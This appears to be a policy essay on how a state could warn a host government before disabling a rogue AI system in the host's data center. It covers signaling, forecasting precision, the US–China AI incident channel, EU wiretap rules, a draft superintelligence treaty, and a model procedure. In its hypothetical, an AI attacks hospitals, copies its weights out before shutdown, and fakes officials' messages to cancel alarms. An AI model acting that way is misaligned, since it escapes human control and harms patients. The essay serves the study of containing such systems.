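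The hidden access in the example is like CANOPY WING, since a software update could close it. The evidence about the attacks is more like the radio intercepts. Other governments can also trace network traffic, and the victims' records may be enough to make the case. The acting state can therefore share the traffic records and keep the method secret. This also limits the risk that clandestine capabilities spread to others, which *Correspondence*, a published exchange, discusses (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020).

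*Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long's longer study of peacetime military competition, reaches a similar conclusion about when states signal. Holmes adds that a state can reveal what it can do while concealing how. That is good advice for impressing an adversary, but the acting state wants to reassure the host. Saying that it can switch off the host's servers, but refusing to say how, would alarm the host instead.

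A state that wants to deter rivals has a different reason to reveal its abilities. The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss in *Superintelligence Strategy* deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. But a state that has revealed that it can disable data centers will be an early suspect whenever one fails, so staying silent after an attack would protect it less.

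### What the host's reply reveals

The calculation treats advance notice as one decision, but the acting state can learn from the host's response and change its plan. Suppose it asks the host to have technicians at the building within the hour. It expects compliance from 80 percent of hosts that mean to help and 10 percent of those that don't. If the technicians arrive, its estimate of c rises from 0.3 to 0.77 (0.24 ÷ 0.31), and it can reasonably hand over the rest of the evidence. If nobody comes, c falls to 0.09 and it should switch off the servers at once.

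Acting that quickly might limit survival after a bad response to 0.40, instead of 0.80. The loss from advance notice would then be 43 − 30c, which is 34 for the rival with M at 100, about the same as for simultaneous notice. Only a state that can watch the building and act within minutes has this option.

A promise to send technicians should hardly change the estimate, because a host that wanted to stall would promise the same. More generally, signaling theory holds that a signal is informative when it would be too costly for someone with other intentions to send. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts signaling models to a state trying to convince another that it would not abuse a decisive AI advantage. The other state sees the signal and then chooses whether to start a preventive conflict. The paper considers four kinds of costly signal, including sunk costs, which the sender incurs whatever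 happens next, and tying its hands, which makes it costly for the sender to break its word later.

A host that cuts off paying customers has accepted a sunk cost, so its action is better evidence than its ambassador's assurances. The acting state also needs to be believed. Setting q at 0.03 assumes that the host believes the warning, but a state preparing a real attack might also claim to be targeting only one AI system. The acting state could make its claim more believable by offering to let the host's engineers inspect the affected machines alongside its own, or to give up its hidden access afterwards. The paper is an imperfect guide here, because it is about reassuring a rival over long-term intentions, while the ambassador has two days at most.

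### How today's choice affects the next one

A warning that turns out to be accurate makes the host more likely to help next time. If a secret operation comes to light, c may fall for every later request, including requests to other governments that read about it. A host that has emptied a data center because of a false warning will be slower to do it again. The formula leaves out these effects. It also treats lawful and unlawful options alike, though a state that acts unlawfully may owe compensation and find it harder to complain when others do the same.

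Repeated dealings don't necessarily make rivals more cooperative. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China. In the single-round version, both would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated rounds, decisive new weapons or the possibility of a preemptive strike made the competition worse in his models. Cooperation could become possible once he included dangers to both sides, such as misaligned AI. An acting state that warns a rival should therefore probably focus more on showing that the AI system threatens them both than on earning the rival's gratitude.

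The acting state might also lose less by telling an organization that can keep secrets. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) studied what states told the IAEA about suspected nuclear violations. After the agency improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. In the example, such a body could vouch for the evidence without revealing its source to the host, which might raise c. Carnegie and Carson warn that this arrangement gives well-informed states subtle influence, so a rival might distrust the body's verdict.

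### Whether the numbers are too precise

The probabilities in this example are guesses. Many analysts would object that nobody can know whether a rival has a 0.3 or a 0.4 chance of helping, and that writing such numbers down makes guesswork look like science. But people who avoid numbers still have to judge whether help is likely enough to justify a warning, and people who use vague words may not notice that they disagree. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at about 30 percent but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

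*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which recounts this story, tested whether precise forecasts are more accurate by rounding 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics to match the vaguer expressions that analysts use. Rounding to two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", made the average error score 31 percent worse. Three categories made it about 12 percent worse. With the seven categories that US intelligence recommends, the loss was under 1 percent on average, though it was larger for the best forecasters. So "unlikely" may be nearly as useful as 0.3 if everyone agrees what range it covers.

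This is good evidence against the general objection, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate c for a rogue AI system. The forecasts covered events such as elections and economic growth, and were made on average 76 days before the question closed. Results for very small and very large probabilities were also mixed, except among the best forecasters. An ordinary analyst's distinction between a q of 0.03 and 0.05 may therefore mean little. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, accepted in an email to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real".

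Numbers also affect how people decide. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found in survey experiments with national security professionals that decision-makers who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. That is usually healthy, but an acting state that keeps gathering information may run out of time. People who had to produce the numbers themselves became more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating. It would help to have several people, including someone who knows the host's government well, estimate c separately before seeing one another's figures.

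The leaders can then look at the range instead of the average. If the estimates for an ally run from 0.75 to 0.95, advance notice is the best option across the whole range, and nobody needs to settle the exact figure. If the estimates for a less familiar host run from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall on both sides of the thresholds, and the analysts should spend their remaining time on that disagreement.

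## Agreeing on notice before an emergency

Much of the uncertainty in that comparison is about how the host will respond. Two governments can reduce it by agreeing in advance whom to call, what a warning will look like, how quickly the host will answer and what the acting state may do if it doesn't. Governments already have such arrangements for missile tests, ship searches and wiretaps. The United States and China have announced a channel for AI but published very little about how it will work.

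### How an agreement shortens the lead time

In the example, the ambassador calls on Tuesday about an operation planned for Thursday. Much of the time in between would go to tasks that have little to do with the AI system. The figures below are invented, but the order of the tasks is realistic.

| What the host has to do | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Get the message to someone with authority | 3 hours | 5 minutes |
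| Confirm that it is genuine | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Work out what the acting state is asking for | 4 hours | 20 minutes |
| Decide whether the law allows it | 24 hours | 30 minutes |
| Cut the building's outside connections | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Total | 36 hours | 2 hours |

An AI system that learned of the warning at the start of the 36 hours could copy a one-terabyte model out over a connection of about 62 megabits per second. Copying it in two hours would take 1.1 gigabits per second. An agreement therefore helps most if the link is slow or the data-center company caps outbound traffic, because on a fast link the system could finish in well under two hours.

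The shorter lead time also makes a leak less likely to save the AI system, so the acting state needs less trust in the host to choose warning over silence.

Fixed message formats save time because the recipient knows where to look for each fact. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every test launch of a long-range ballistic missile. Each notice gave the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact, and went through dedicated centers in the two capitals.

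A known channel also makes a warning more believable, which matters more for AI than it did for missiles. A capable AI system might be able to imitate an official's voice or send a convincing email that cancels the alarm. Messages would be much harder to fake on a line that both sides test regularly, with agreed codes and no connection to the networks the system has entered.

Consent is the most ambitious thing to settle beforehand. A 2004 agreement between the United States and Liberia covers ships in international waters that one side suspects of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials. If the United States asks to board a Liberian-flagged ship and Liberia doesn't answer within two hours of acknowledging the request, the United States may treat the silence as permission. Because Liberia must first acknowledge the request, the United States can't gain permission by sending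 a message that no one reads.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China took a first step toward such an arrangement in September 2026. Associated Press' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) reports that on September 20, during talks in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a proposed notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The White House announced the result late on September 25, after President Xi Jinping's state visit, and Beijing did the same the next day.

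ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical. In the American text, the two countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text has "AI incidents" instead. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the old one throughout. The difference seems harmless for now, but it would be less so in a form that a duty officer has to fill in at night, because both sides need the same definition of what counts as an incident.

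Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what the two sides would tell each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November, and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

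In a speech on November 10, Bessent described a direct channel through which the two countries would alert each other to serious incidents, and said that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that, in Bessent's account, each government would notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. As of November 17, the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what would qualify as a serious incident or what either side should do after an alert.

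Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions plans for an "action plan" for strategic stability. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working. The two presidents may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in the month.

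#### Whether it covers action on the other's territory

The published texts do not cover action by one country against AI infrastructure in the other. The term "AI incidents" is broad enough to include a foreign shutdown, but Bessent described warnings about a country's own models. Unlike a report of a domestic problem, such as an escaped model, a warning that a government is about to switch off servers in the other country's capital announces an intrusion. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly promised to give such a warning or to respond calmly to one.

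The channel could still help in some versions of the example. Suppose an American developer loses control of a system running in a Chinese data center. The United States would have reason to warn China about the American model, and China could disconnect the data center itself. If the developer and the data center are both Chinese and the hospitals are American, the duty to warn falls on China, which may not know that anything is wrong. The United States could presumably use the channel to ask for help, but China has made no public commitment to answer within a given time.

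The lack of shared criteria is a problem even for simple warnings. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without agreement on when an incident calls for notice and how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two capitals need to talk regularly before such a crisis. This advice is sensible, because officials who have already exchanged many routine messages will find it easier to judge a new one.

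### Reaching the people who would respond

Even a warning sent weeks ahead can fail if it doesn't reach the people who need it. On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody passed the notice on to the Russian radar crews. The crews saw a large rocket that resembled a missile fired from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated, and officers tracked the rocket for several minutes before they concluded that it was heading away from Russia.

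Specialists disagree about how dangerous this was, and some doubt that Russia ever came close to launching anything, but they agree that communication failed. Norway had given ordinary advance notice, far earlier than a state planning to disable AI infrastructure could risk, yet it didn't reach the people watching the screens.

In the AI example, a message to the foreign ministry would not by itself reach the people who might retaliate or those who might restart the servers. An agreement should therefore name the offices that must hear of a warning within minutes. The two governments should test the arrangement by sending a practice message and checking who has received it. The list of offices should still be short, to limit leaks.

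A channel can also fail because the host may decline to use it. In February 2023 the US military shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. The Pentagon said that it had immediately requested a secure call between the two countries' defense chiefs, and that China had refused. An acting state that plans to explain itself as the servers go down should prepare for the same response. This is a reason to include a written message that takes effect when it arrives, even if the host refuses to talk.

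### Europe's rule for wiretaps

Article 31 of EU Directive 2014/41 is probably the closest existing rule to what an acting state would need. It applies when one member state intercepts the communications of a person in another without needing the second state's technical help. The intercepting state is in much the same position as the acting state with its hidden access.

A state that orders a wiretap must notify another country beforehand if it knows, when giving the order, that the target is or will be there. If it finds out later, it must notify that country immediately, even if the wiretap has ended. Both kinds of notice use a standard form. The notified state then has up to 96 hours to object, but only if its own law would not allow the wiretap in a similar domestic case. It can demand that the wiretap stop, and it can forbid or set conditions on the use of material already collected.

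Two parts of this design would carry over well to AI. The first makes the duty to give notice depend on knowing the location. An acting state that knows which building it will disable would have to warn the host first. If a copy appeared in another country during the operation, the acting state would have to notify that country as soon as it found out. The second limits the host's objections. A host that would disconnect a system for attacking its own hospitals could not refuse to disconnect one for attacking foreign hospitals.

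#### EncroChat

The best-known test of the rule came from EncroChat, an encrypted phone service that many criminals used. French investigators found its server in Roubaix and used it in the spring of 2020 to install spying software on customers' phones. The operation affected 32,477 users in 122 countries, including about 4,600 in Germany. German police and prosecutors had heard about the plan on March 9, at a video conference that Eurojust organized. They began receiving data on German users in early April.

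A Berlin court later asked the European Court of Justice about France's obligations to Germany. On April 30, 2024, the Court held that infiltrating the phones counted as interception under Article 31, so France had to notify the authority Germany had designated for this purpose. If the intercepting state can't identify that authority, it may notify any authority it considers suitable, which must pass the notice on. The Court also held that the rule protects the people under surveillance as well as the notified state's sovereignty.

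German police knew about the operation informally, but that did not settle whether Germany had received the notice the law required. Telling a friendly contact in the host's intelligence service could leave an acting state with the same uncertainty.

The case also offers some evidence that officials in several countries can keep a plan secret. They knew about this one from March 9, but EncroChat did not tell its customers to throw away their phones until the night of June 12, about three months later. That is much longer than the two days in the example. But the officials all belonged to police and prosecution services that wanted the operation to succeed, as did the police groups behind Emotet and Endgame. A government whose own company is the target would not have that reason to keep the secret.

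France kept the technical details of its software secret on national-defense grounds. The Court ruled that a criminal court must disregard evidence that is likely to have a decisive influence on its findings of fact if the defendant cannot comment on that evidence effectively. A host state may also be unwilling to rely on evidence its engineers can't examine.

The 96 hours are the weakest part of the analogy. A wiretap leaves the target in place, and a late objection still has an effect because a court can refuse to use the recordings. An AI system could copy itself elsewhere many times in four days. If the acting state disables it before the host can object, a late objection has an effect only if the host can switch the servers back on and find everything intact.

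### The draft superintelligence treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, published it in November 2025. The proposed agreement would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, that restricts large AI training runs and dangerous research. No government has adopted it. Its rules directly address cases where one state suspects another of hiding prohibited AI work.

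Under the treaty, if there is credible evidence against a site, the host state must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and the site stays under observation in the meantime. This works fairly well for AI chips, which the treaty mostly tries to control, because loading thousands of servers onto trucks takes time and could be detected by satellite or by a person at the gate. But neither would detect model weights being sent out over a cable. To adapt the rule to a loss of control, the parties would have to monitor or cut the site's outbound network traffic from the moment they asked for the inspection.

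The draft also allows "protective actions" against the development of superintelligence, from cyber operations to military strikes. They are a last resort, after measures such as sanctions unless there is no time. Each one requires a public Protective Action Statement "at initiation or as soon as security permits". The statement must:

- explain the protective purpose of the action;
- identify the AI activities and assets that the state is targeting;
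- give the conditions under which the action will end;
- commit the state to stopping once those conditions are met.

Other parties agree not to treat an action that follows the rules as a provocation and not to retaliate for it. This is a bold form of advance consent because it extends to the use of force.

As a notice to the host, the statement has gaps. It tells the host why the operation is happening and when it will end, which would help prevent a misreading, but it does not have to include evidence or say which machines are safe to restart. It is also public, so a leader who would rather call the outage a technical fault loses that option. And "as soon as security permits" sets no deadline, so a state hunting for other copies could postpone its statement for months and still claim to be complying. A better rule would require private notice to the host within an hour and allow only the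 public version to wait.

The draft might not cover the example, because it is about preventing superintelligence. A system that breaks into hospitals may be dangerous but still far from superintelligent.

### Whether a state would honor advance consent

A government can easily consent when it has nothing to lose by it. Many ships that fly Liberia's flag belong to foreign companies, so when American sailors search one, the loss falls mostly on someone other than Liberia. The example is similar because the AI system belongs to a foreign company and only runs in the host's data center, so the host might well keep its promise.

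Such an agreement would be much harder for a host whose own leading company had built the system, or whose army used it. A government that has spent billions on a model will find reasons why the agreement does not apply. It can say that the system is under control or that the evidence is weak, or it can withdraw its consent. The acting state could complain that the host had broken its promise, but by then the weights might have been moved elsewhere.

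The usual reply is that a host that refuses today may need the same help next year, when someone else's system is attacking its banks. This reciprocity is a real incentive for states that expect to be hosts and victims about equally often. The incentive is weaker for a country with most of the data centers and strong defenses.

A host government is more likely to keep a smaller promise. It will more readily let its carriers disconnect one building for twelve hours than let foreigners erase a model, because it can reverse the disconnection and still have the model afterwards. The two governments can also make a promise easier to keep than to break by having the host give its carriers a standing order to isolate a building when the duty officer sends a certain code. Keeping the promise then takes one call, and a minister would have to intervene to break it. Even with these measures, advance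 consent isn't dependable when the host wants the model more than it fears it.

### Whether a rival could use the procedure as cover

The acting state could also abuse the host's consent. It could falsely claim that a rival's AI system was out of control to justify shutting down the cluster where it was being trained. It could raise false alarms to learn which offices respond, or demand an inspection to look at the hardware.

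Cyprus shows how badly open-ended consent can turn out. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to take action to restore the island's constitutional order. After a Greek-backed coup in July 1974, Turkey invaded, citing the treaty, and its troops are still in the north. The Cypriot government denies that the treaty ever permitted force. The dispute was possible because the treaty did not specify what kind of action was allowed, how long it could last or who would judge it.

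An agreement on AI could at least answer those questions. Outside review is the most obvious safeguard, but a neutral state or expert body can't hold a hearing in half an hour. It could quickly check the victims' traffic records, and decide afterwards whether the operation was justified and who should pay for the damage. A government that plans only one decisive act of sabotage won't care much about a later verdict, so review mostly deters states that expect to use the procedure again.

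Evidence standards would stop cruder abuses. The parties could require records from at least two victims, with times and addresses that the host's engineers can compare with their own logs. A rival could fabricate its own records, but making them match the host's logs would be harder. Even matching logs could mislead, because a capable attacker might forge traffic through somebody else's building. The standard should also be low enough for a real victim to meet while its hospitals are under attack.

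The main protection against false alarms is to allow only reversible measures, because they limit what a liar can gain. If the procedure allows only a twelve-hour disconnection, the host might lose half a day of a training run to a false alarm. That would be expensive, and a rival could do it repeatedly, so the parties could suspend a state's right to use the procedure after a false alarm made in bad faith. A state that used the procedure for sabotage would then gain little and would have identified itself as the saboteur.

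These safeguards slow the response somewhat, and they exclude physical strikes. It is disputed whether a state can consent by treaty, years ahead, to another state's use of force on its territory. Even if it can, a missile strike cannot be reversed, so an agreement between states that don't trust each other should not permit one.

### A model procedure for the example

Suppose the host and the acting state, neither allies nor enemies, had agreed on a procedure a year earlier. It might run as follows, though the two governments would have to adjust the times to their own networks.

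1. **Preparation.** Each government names a duty office that works around the clock and can order carriers to disconnect a data center. It also names the military and cyber officials whom the office must tell at once. The two offices exchange codes, choose a neutral state as reviewer and run an unannounced test every month.
2. **The warning.** The acting state's duty officer calls on the agreed line. The officer gives the code, says that an AI system is attacking hospitals, states that the host is not the target, and asks the host to isolate a site. The officer names the building only once the carriers' engineers are on the call. Nobody contacts the developer.
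3. **The answer.** The host has 30 minutes from acknowledging the warning to isolate the building or refuse with reasons. If it does neither, the acting state may pause the AI system's servers for up to twelve hours. It may not erase anything or use force. If the weights start to leave during the 30 minutes, it may pause the servers immediately and must say so on the same call.
4. **The evidence.** Within an hour of the warning, the acting state sends the victims' traffic records to the host and the reviewer. The host's engineers compare them with the data center's logs and report any hospital or emergency service that the outage has affected.
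5. **The decision.** Before the twelve hours end, the reviewer gives a provisional opinion. If the records match, the host keeps the AI system's machines off and secures the disks under joint seal. If they don't, it reconnects the building, and the acting state pays for the outage.
6. **The account.** Within a day, the acting state lists the servers it touched, says whether it still has access, and agrees with the host on when to close it. The host decides what to tell the public.

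If the host refuses in step 3, the procedure gives the acting state no right to go ahead. It would have to rely on general international law, under which its warning could count as the demand required before a countermeasure. Because of the twelve-hour limit, the procedure also can't settle who keeps the weights. The two governments would have to negotiate that while the disks stay under seal.
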